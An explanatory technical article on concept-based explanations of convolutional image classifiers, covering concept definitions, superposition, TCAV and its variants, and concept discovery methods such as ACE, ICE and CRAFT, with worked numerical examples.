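# Concept-based explanations of convolutional neural networks and the limits of what they measure

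## What is a concept inside a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes, such as "car" or "dog", by passing each image through a series of layers. Each layer computes patterns from the output of the layer before it. The network learns these patterns during training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until most example images are classified correctly. People can learn very little from the weights alone. Concept-based explanations are meant to describe what the network has learned in the words people use for pictures, such as "wheel", "striped" or "grass". In this sense, a concept is a property of images that people can recognise (a colour, texture, part, object or background) and that is associated with some pattern of activity in the network.

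A convolutional network can recognise a car from its parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a car detector in one of the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The detector's weights show that it responds to signs of windows in the upper part of its field of view and signs of wheels in the lower part.

### From pixels to a class score

The basic working part is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) uses a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, and a filter that covers a 5 by 5 patch in all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The result, called an activation, is high where the patch resembles the filter's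 pattern. Sliding the filter over every position gives a 28 by 28 map of activations, called a channel (some papers say "neuron" or "filter"). Six filters give six channels, which can also be read as a 28 by 28 grid of locations with a list of six activations at each. Most definitions of a concept start from the list of activations at a location.

The network then usually sets negative activations to zero, a step called ReLU, and the next layer's filters slide over these channels instead of over pixels. This is one reason later layers respond to more complex things. A first-layer filter takes only pixels as input, and Li and colleagues note that such filters often end up detecting oriented edges and contrasting colours. Filters several layers later can combine edges into curves and curves into a wheel. Deeper filters tend to respond to structures such as eyes or letters.

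What an activation can detect also depends on the size of its receptive field, the area of the input image that can affect it. With filters K pixels wide and no shrinking of the maps between layers, L layers give a receptive field of 1 + L(K − 1) pixels on a side. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters therefore cover 21 pixels, which might hold a headlight but not a car. At that rate, a network would need 112 layers before one activation could depend on the full width of a 224-pixel image. Designers avoid this by shrinking the maps, often with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. After one such step, a 3 by 3 filter widens the receptive field by four pixels instead of two. Pooling also makes the result less sensitive to a wheel's exact position.

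A large receptive field permits abstraction but doesn't guarantee it. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, followed by later units that are more abstract because they respond to both. Depth affected concepts differently in *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that maps chosen concepts onto images layer by layer. Its maps for "car" were poor in the earlier layers, while its maps for smaller things, such as church pews, were finer there.

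The network turns its last layer's activations into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Researchers often study what the car logit depends on by computing its gradient, which is how fast the logit changes when an activation changes slightly. If raising a wheel activation by 0.1 raises the car logit by 0.03, the gradient with respect to that activation is about 0.3. This value holds only for one image and for small changes. Finding out what would happen if the wheel activation went to zero takes a separate experiment, called ablation.

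### Where a network looks and what it sees there

The most familiar explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that mattered most to an output. If the heatmap for "car" highlights the front wheel, a reader learns where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to the round outline, the spokes, the black rubber or the strip of road under the tyre. Each of these would lead to different mistakes on new photographs. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives this limitation of heatmaps as the main reason to use concepts. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes explanations by location from explanations by meaning.

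*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues in which some heatmap methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such maps cannot reveal much about what the network learned. The methods that passed the test tended to produce noisy maps.

I would not push the contrast too far, though.

The same paper applies a heatmap method to a hidden layer and combines it with concepts found there. Many concept methods end by mapping where each concept appears. These maps have any faults of the underlying method, but each also comes with a testable claim about content, such as "wheel".

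### Four things that papers call a concept

Poeta and colleagues observe that the literature defines "concept" in very different ways. For image networks, most definitions fall into four groups. All four start from the list of activations at one location in a layer, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per channel.

The simplest definition of a concept is a single channel. Under this definition, if "wheel" is channel 212, for example, a wheel is present wherever that channel's activation is high.

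A second reading equates a concept with a direction across channels, called a concept vector. To find how strongly the concept is present, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the vector and sums the results. In a layer with three channels, activations of (2, 1, 0) and a wheel vector of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single channel is the special case where only one entry is nonzero, as in (1, 0, 0). *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds on this reading, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report evidence for preferring it to single channels, since Fong and a co-author represented concepts better with weighted combinations of filters than with one filter.

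Other papers find concepts by cutting images into regions, running each region through the network and grouping the regions that produce similar activations. Each group is a concept, represented in calculations by its average activation, called the centroid. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) finds concepts this way. A person looking at a group may name it "wheel", or may find no good name for it.

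Finally, a concept can be a subspace, which contains every combination of several directions. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that this is the most general linear definition of a concept, and that a single direction is the one-dimensional case. Wheels might vary along several directions, such as with viewing angle or type of hubcap, and a subspace can include all of them. In their experiments, it took far fewer subspaces than single directions to account for a given share of the network's prediction. However, a subspace has no single direction that corresponds to "more wheel".

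One method can combine these readings. Kowal and colleagues compute a direction for each cluster, while Vielhaben and colleagues turn clusters into subspaces. Still, a score for "wheel" as a channel and a score for "wheel" as a subspace measure different objects, so comparing the scores directly makes little sense.

### Superposition

Single channels sometimes behave like concepts, as the car detector in InceptionV1 does. But Olah and colleagues also found a channel in that network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a quality that cats and cars share. The layer after the car detector has no channel that detects only cars, and instead spreads "car" over several channels that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

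In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has channels, so one channel responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves space. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually separate the two even when they share a channel.

A single number can store two concepts. For example, it might go up by one for a wheel and down by one for a dog's snout, so that a later layer can read a positive value as "wheel" and a negative value as "snout". But a photograph of a dog beside a car gives zero, and both concepts disappear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such cross-talk "interference". It reports that, for two concepts in one dimension, a readout with a ReLU step recovers both almost perfectly as the concepts become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's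 variation unexplained.

A channel with mixed responses does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer may hold no more concepts than channels, with the concepts' directions all at right angles to one another, and still have mixed channels because those directions do not line up with the channels. In that case, the right concept vector measures "wheel" without interference from other concepts, whereas under superposition even the right vector picks up some "snout".

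A single channel does not reliably correspond to one concept. *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that several methods combine channels for this reason, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) shows channels whose strongest responses follow no consistent pattern. Connections between channels are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues observe that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

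Directions still need to be tested. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model, in which people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found one in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of random collections of sentences. The experiment used text, but a convincing row of example images is also weak evidence that a network uses the concept they seem to share.

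### Three families of method

Some methods test whether a layer's activations encode a labelled concept, which someone has chosen in advance and defined by example images. The best-known tool for this is the concept activation vector (CAV). Other methods search a layer's activations for discovered concepts, which people name afterwards if they can.

Other methods split the network's output into a sum of terms, one for each concept. For the car logit, one term might be for wheels and another for windows, and these methods treat each term as that concept's contribution.

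Distillation methods build a simpler model that imitates the network, and people interpret that model instead. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) lists rules, decision trees, graphs and linear models among these models.

Little in these families depends on convolution itself, which is useful because other architectures are now widely used too. Li and colleagues teach that convolutional networks dominated from about 2012 to 2020 and that transformers have since taken over. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and each patch can use information from all the others from the first layer, so the receptive field doesn't grow steadily with depth. The two architectures are closer in accuracy than this history suggests. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that better training brought plain transformers level with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with similar amounts of computation.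 *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) notes that large filters and updated training helped convolutional networks close much of their gap with transformers, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) also describes recent convolutional designs as competitive.

Many concept methods work on both convolutional networks and transformers. Vielhaben and colleagues applied theirs to a vision transformer, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* covers one network of each type. Showing where a concept appears in an image takes more care with a transformer, because the correspondence between locations in a layer and places in the image emerges during training, while a convolutional network has it by design.

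### The question of how concepts combine

The car detector shows that a network can build "car" from "wheel" and "window", but Olah and colleagues established this by inspecting weights one small circuit at a time. A general method for measuring how simpler concepts form complex ones would quantify the link between a concept in one layer and a concept in a later one. Research has mostly focused on other questions. Wan and colleagues find that work on the feature-extraction layers is still at an early stage and mostly targets the top ones. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) includes a table of concept representations, only some of which are hierarchical.

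*CHAIN* (2020) computed how much concepts in shallow layers contribute to concepts in deep ones. Kowal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no existing approach could quantify such effects across layers when both concepts are spread over many channels, a claim that needs some qualification given the earlier work. *ConceptFlow* (2025) traces pathways from pen strokes to digits and from colours and textures to animals. *FaCT* (2025) reports that a "curve" concept contributes 2.9% to the activation of a "wheel" concept.

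FaCT writes the wheel activation as a sum of contributions from earlier concepts, and "curve" supplies 2.9% of that sum. This percentage does not measure how much of the wheel activation would remain if the network lost "curve", or whether "curve" matters more when spokes are also present. It makes "curve" a sub-concept of "wheel" only in the sense that "curve" contributes to the wheel activation from an earlier layer, not in the sense of being a part of a wheel or a kind of wheel.

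## How can one test whether a layer encodes a chosen concept?

Measuring how much "curve" contributes to "wheel" requires first finding both concepts in the network. If a concept is labelled, one can look for a channel or a direction whose activations follow the labels.

### Comparing channels with labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each channel on how well its activation map picks out a concept's pixels. To do this, they assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

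The procedure for one channel runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed. Each activation map is coarser than its image, so interpolation enlarges it to the image's size. The pixels above the threshold form the channel's mask. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's labelled area divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the images. If a mask covers 1,000 pixels, labelled wheels cover 3,000 and the two share 400, the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11.

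A channel counts as a detector when its best score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each would exceed it by sharing 77 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many channels qualify but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained on photographs of scenes. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth and last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak first-layer result to Broden, which has few suitable names for low-level patterns. This matters for any study of how concepts combine, because the concepts being combined are in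 the early layers, where the labels are poorest.

Bau and colleagues also compared channels with random directions, each a mixture of channels. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 such mixtures, chosen so that later layers could undo the mixing exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Channels therefore match labelled concepts far better than random directions do, though the direction that best matches a concept may still not be a channel.

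### Concepts spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested that possibility with the same images. For each of 682 concepts, they learned one weight per channel, added up the weighted masks, and compared the result with the best single channel on images held back from training. The combination did at least as well for 92% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76% in its fifth. When the task was only to say whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 85% to 90% in every layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects, so they may reflect the difficulty of learning the weights more than any advantage of single channels.

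The number of channels needed depended on the concept and the task. In recognising whether a concept was present, performance stopped improving at about 50 fifth-layer channels for most categories, but at only about 15 for scenes. In marking the concept's pixels, performance was best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Some channels also matched several concepts, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were the best single choice for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, because that layer has so few channels that each would be the best choice for about 11 concepts on average.

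The learned weights form a concept vector, and Fong and Vedaldi compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Among vectors learned for marking a concept's pixels, the nearest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Among vectors learned for recognising whether a concept is present, the nearest were two parts of a dog, "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Because the nearest vectors depend on the task even within the same layer, similarity is a poor guide to sub-concepts unless one knows how the vectors were learned.

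### Concept activation vectors

Marking pixels is slow, but testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) needs only a set of example images for each concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and in one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

To test whether a layer encodes "stripes", one collects striped images and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and records the layer's activations. For each image, the activations of all channels at all locations form a list, a. A layer with 512 channels and 7 by 7 maps gives 25,088 numbers per image.

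One then trains a linear classifier on these lists to find weights w and a constant b such that, as far as possible, the weighted sum w·a, plus b, is positive for striped images and negative for random ones. The boundary between the two groups is the flat surface where w·a + b = 0. Moving along that surface leaves w·a unchanged, so w is at right angles to it, and w points towards the striped side because w·a + b is positive there. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), v.

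The classifier's accuracy on new images is the usual evidence that the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found high accuracy for colours throughout a network, while accuracy for objects rose in later layers. But a layer can encode a concept, such as stripes, that the rest of the network does not use.

### From a vector to a TCAV score

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", Kim and colleagues measure how the zebra logit changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the CAV. If h(a) is the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations, this sensitivity is the directional derivative

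S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

where ∇h(a) is the logit's gradient, with one entry per activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. The Visual Concept Connectome later extended this test to pairs of layers.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two activations and the classifier learns w = (4, −3). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, −0.6). For one zebra photograph the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), so S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, and a step of 0.1 along v would raise the zebra logit by about 0.028. For a second photograph the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), so S = 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10. If S is positive for nine photographs out of ten, the score is 0.9.

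A classifier will also find some vector that separates one random set of images from another, so a single score is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 would pass, while 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 would not. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, vectors for "dotted" gave high zebra scores but failed the test. A vector can still pass if it is stable but represents something other than the chosen concept.

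Kim and colleagues checked the scores against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with written captions, varying how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how far each network relied on the picture. For cabs, this accuracy and the score for the picture were high in all four networks, while for cucumbers both rose as the captions became less reliable. The agreement is encouraging, but the experiment compared two very different cues and tested the order of the scores more than their size.

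### What a score of 0.9 means

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that, for 90% of the tested zebra images, a tiny step along the stripes vector would raise the zebra logit. It doesn't mean that stripes supply 90% of the logit, that the network would fail without them, or that they are more important than a concept that scores 0.7.

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity S, not its magnitude. If S is 0.01 for nine zebra photographs and −2 for the tenth, the score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is about −0.19. If S is 2 for nine photographs and −0.01 for the tenth, the score is still 0.9, but the average is about 1.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could include magnitude, but they chose the fraction because it is easy to interpret. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so a concept with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as one that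 always lowers the logit.

Counting signs also makes scores unstable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and found the same in experiments on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling, because when S is close to zero for some images, a very small change in the vector flips its sign. They warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They advise splitting a fixed supply of random images over many runs and averaging the scores.

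*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes the score instead. It replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the steepness, so images with S near zero count as about one half. With α = 10, the two invented cases above score about 0.49 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 each. Schnoor and colleagues show that, under a Gaussian model and with a suitable α, one vector trained on all the images matches the average of the repeated runs with no more variance. Their advice against splitting the images therefore applies to the smooth score, while Wenkmann and Garreau's advice applies to the original one. The smooth score still levels off at 1, so it cannot measure how much of the zebra logit comes from stripes.

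### Accuracy without the concept

All of this assumes that the vector stands for stripes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether a classifier's accuracy is good evidence that a vector stands for its concept. They trained ordinary classifiers for 148 kinds of object, such as "horse", on a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. They then gathered images without horses that the horse classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to pick out those images without ever giving it a horse as an example.

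On new images, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy at recognising their objects and the ones trained on mistakes averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity follows from the design, since the second set consists of images to which the first classifier responded. The design doesn't explain the 74% accuracy as easily. Much of what these classifiers learn seems to be things that often appear with the object.

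Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging a vector by how closely its response matches the object's outline and whether it holds up when the image is altered. Vectors scored better on these measures when they were trained without regard to an object's position and tied to the places where the object appears.

### Separating a concept and representing it

A classifier can find the wrong direction for a concept even when no other feature in the images is correlated with the concept, because the direction that best separates two groups of activations may differ from the direction in which the concept changes them.

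Another invented layer has two activations. Stripes add 1 to the first activation and leave the second alone, while lighting adds the same random amount to both. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the lighting. A classifier therefore learns a vector close to (0.71, −0.71), whereas adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0). If the zebra logit depends only on the second activation, its gradient is (0, 1). The classifier's vector gives S = −0.71, so stripes appear to lower the zebra logit, but the correct value is zero because stripes don't change the second activation.

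Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed pattern-based CAVs to avoid this error. Their method predicts each activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. Each entry of the vector is the covariance between one activation and the label, divided by the label's variance. With yes-or-no labels, the vector points from the average activations of the other images towards those of the concept images. In the example this gives (1, 0), provided the lighting is the same on average in both sets.

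Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using pairs of images with and without a concept, made for instance by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin. They treated the difference in activations within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on three datasets, pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction, while classifier vectors separated the images better. The reference direction is itself a difference between activations, which suits the pattern-based method, but it also directly measures what adding a timestamp does to the layer.

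Another test used drawings of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the wing, defined each class. The networks had to rely on that part, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested, but classifier vectors did so on only one. In one case, noise in a classifier vector made the sensitivity to a class-defining wing negative.

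Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier vectors for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Taking a difference of averages has other advantages for measuring sensitivity. In a test on tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation, and they cite a measured average speed-up of about 46 times. *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept heatmaps, also builds its vectors from a difference of averages.

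### Concepts that occur together

Taking averages does not help if striped images also tend to contain grass, because the difference of averages will include grass too. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this problem, called entanglement, in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), using simple generated images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained two networks to recognise striped triangles, one on images where colour and shape were independent and the other on images where only triangles could be red. Only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first network, but "red" also had high scores in the second.

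Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading, since the second network missed none of the 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably didn't use colour. But a network could use colour without making mistakes, because red is real evidence for a triangle in the second set of images. The score alone doesn't show whether the network uses red or whether the "red" vector encodes "triangle".

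They recommend checking whether the similarities between vectors make sense, and a skin-cancer example shows why. For a network that identifies melanoma, the scores for medical concepts were fairly consistent across layers and looked plausible to a clinical eye, with irregular features counting towards cancer. But the vectors for regular and irregular blood-vessel structures were more similar to each other than to any other concept. Both had used images without such structures as their negative examples, so they may have learned "has visible vessels". With random negative images, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful. (How far explanations depend on the choice of images is a larger problem.)

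In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) propose reducing the overlap between concept vectors by training them together. They start from pattern-based vectors and add a penalty that grows as the cosine similarities between different concepts' vectors move away from zero. On photographs of celebrities, where "beard" and "necktie" occur together, and on artificial birds with deliberately correlated beaks and tails, the vectors became almost exactly perpendicular. They still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before.

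The penalty, however, favors perpendicular vectors regardless of how the network stores the concepts. If the network stores "beard" and "moustache" in overlapping directions, perpendicular vectors misdescribe it, even if they separate the concepts well. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has channels, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Erogullari and colleagues assume instead that the layer has far more channels than concepts.

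### Position in the image and depth in the network

Because a CAV has a separate entry for every channel at every location, it can also encode where the concept was in the example images. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the vector's part for each location. When the examples had stripes only on the left, the parts for the right had almost no length. Such vectors can show that position matters to a network. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" scored high, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ from those of random vectors. Where position should not matter, it can be varied across the example images. Randomly flipping the images raised the accuracy of the vectors for dark borders, a possible source of error in skin photographs.

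Two vectors for the same concept in different layers would be equivalent if adding the first in the earlier layer always had the same effect as adding the second in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, if the function between the layers is smooth, it must be the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form. An error remained even when they adjusted the later vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

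Scores from different layers can contradict each other. For a network recognising solid red squares, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In ResNet50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. In 23% of cases with generated shapes and 14% with photographs, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite direction of influence from the rest.

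Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers capture different components of the same concept, and they recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (2025) instead compresses the vectors from all layers into a common form, aligns them through training, and merges them into one. This gives a single result for "stripes", but it hides how the network's representation of stripes changes with depth, which one would need to see to learn how the concept forms.

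## How are concepts found in a layer without labels?

Tests with labelled concepts cover only the concepts someone thought to test. A person who tests a basketball classifier for "ball" and "hoop" will not find out that it relies on the players' jerseys. Discovery methods instead find recurring patterns in a layer's activations, and people then name those patterns.

### Clustering pieces of images

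In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method that looks for the concepts of one class at a time. They applied it to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

For the class "police van", ACE takes 50 photographs of police vans and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar neighbouring pixels, which gives 7,250 segments in total. The large segments tend to contain objects, and the small ones tend to contain parts and textures. The network accepts images of only one size, so ACE resizes each segment to fit and pads the rest with grey. It then runs every segment through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer.

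K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each segment to the centre with the most similar activations, and moves each centre to the average of its segments. It repeats these two steps until the groups barely change. Ideally, one group contains tyres and another contains windows.

Many groups contain stray segments, so ACE keeps only the 40 closest to each centre. It also drops whole groups that are unlikely to represent the class, such as twenty pieces of the same lawn. ACE keeps a group if it meets any of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the photographs; they come from more than a quarter of the photographs and outnumber the photographs; or there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. These sizes must refer to the groups before trimming, since 40 segments could not outnumber the 50 photographs. At most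 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain, so the explanation leaves out at least 86% of them.

ACE then ranks the groups by TCAV score. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

In a test with 30 people, participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But a group can look coherent without having an obvious name. When participants described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

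In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes they studied, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. It therefore seems to recognize some classes by their parts even when the parts are not in their usual arrangement. The misclassified collages are harder to interpret, because a collage differs from a photograph in many ways besides the arrangement of its parts.

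ACE sometimes returns near-duplicate concepts, such as separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It also assigns each segment to at most one concept. The grey padding may affect the activations too.

### Factorising the activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection to ACE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ACE's groups are hard to turn back into a prediction, so we can't tell how much of the network's information they lose. The paper's method, ICE, lets us measure that loss.

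ICE works on locations instead of segments. In a layer with 7 by 7 maps, each image supplies 49 lists of activations, with one entry per channel. ICE stacks the lists from all images of a class as the rows of a table, V, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

V ≈ SP

Each row of P is a concept vector, and S records how strongly each concept is present at each location. Neither P nor S may contain negative numbers, so the technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This restriction suits layers that end in ReLU, where activations are never negative. It also means that concepts can only be added together, so a wheel cannot be represented as a car minus everything else.

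The product SP has the same shape as the original activations, so Zhang and colleagues could replace the activations with SP and run the rest of the network. They counted how often the predicted class stayed the same and measured how much the class score changed. They tried 5 to 50 concepts per class in the last convolutional layer of two ResNet50 networks, and compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and allows negative values.

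PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, running the network on the NMF or PCA reconstruction lowered its accuracy by 2% to 5%. The test was fairly easy because it used only five candidate classes per image.

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 157 people online. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted. They then chose which of five rows of examples showed the same concept, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

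| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF was clearly ahead of PCA on all three networks, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. PCA preserved the predictions best, but people found its concepts the hardest to recognise. They did not always realise when they were wrong. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA group got only 38% of answers right but reported 78% confidence in them, about the same as the NMF group.

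### A factorisation by hand

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines ACE's use of image pieces with ICE's factorisation. Its basic step is to factorise the activations of one layer. It also scores each concept's importance and can split a concept into sub-concepts.

To explain "car", CRAFT collects the images that the network classifies as cars, including any that are not cars, because the aim is to describe the network and not the labels. It cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges each crop to full size. This avoids the grey padding, and modern networks are often trained on such crops. CRAFT runs the crops through the network and averages each channel over all locations, a step called pooling. The result is a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel. NMF then looks for tables U and W, with no negative entries, that minimize the sum of squared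 differences between A and UWᵀ. The raised T means that the rows and columns of W are swapped so that U can be multiplied by it. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one crop.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to curves, dark surfaces and glass, and we have three crops:

| Crop | Curve | Dark | Glass |
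| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wheel and window | 2 | 3 | 6 |

These nine numbers form the matrix A. The last row equals half the wheel row plus twice the window row, so two concepts are enough. One choice is (2, 1, 0) for "wheel" and (0, 1, 3) for "window", which are the two columns of W. The strengths in U are then (2, 0) for the wheel crop, (0, 1) for the window crop and (1, 2) for the crop with both. For the crop with both, 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6). The dark channel responds to both concepts, and the factorisation splits its activation of 3 in this crop into 1 for the wheel and 2 for the window.

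The strengths have no natural unit. Doubling the wheel vector to (4, 2, 0) and halving every wheel strength leaves A unchanged, so a strength of 2 for "wheel" and 1 for "window" does not mean that there is twice as much wheel as window.

The concepts can also be ambiguous. Suppose every crop had contained both wheel and window, with strengths (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The activations would be (4, 3, 3), (2, 3, 6) and (2, 2, 3). "Wheel" and "window" still fit these perfectly, but so do the concepts (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), with strengths (1, 0), (0, 1) and (⅓, ⅓). These concepts are "mostly wheel with some window" and "mostly window with some wheel". In the original example, the crops that contain only one concept rule this out. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique. Their algorithm improves U and W in turn until it reaches a local minimum,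 which may not be the best solution overall.

Once W is fixed, CRAFT can describe a new image by finding the non-negative concept strengths that best fit its activations. For activations of (2, 2, 4), the strengths are about 0.94 for "wheel" and 1.31 for "window", which reconstruct the activations as (1.88, 2.24, 3.92). The small difference is the part of the activations that the two concepts do not describe.

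Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems inconsistent with ICE's procedure, which uses the same concept vectors at every location. Two patches of grass with the same activations would get the same concept strengths wherever they were, though a network may well produce different activations for grass near the edge of an image.

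### Finding the concept in the image

A concept attribution map shows where in an image a concept appears. ICE provides one almost directly, since S contains a strength for every location. Zhang and colleagues enlarge that map to the size of the image, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and highlight the areas above 0.5.

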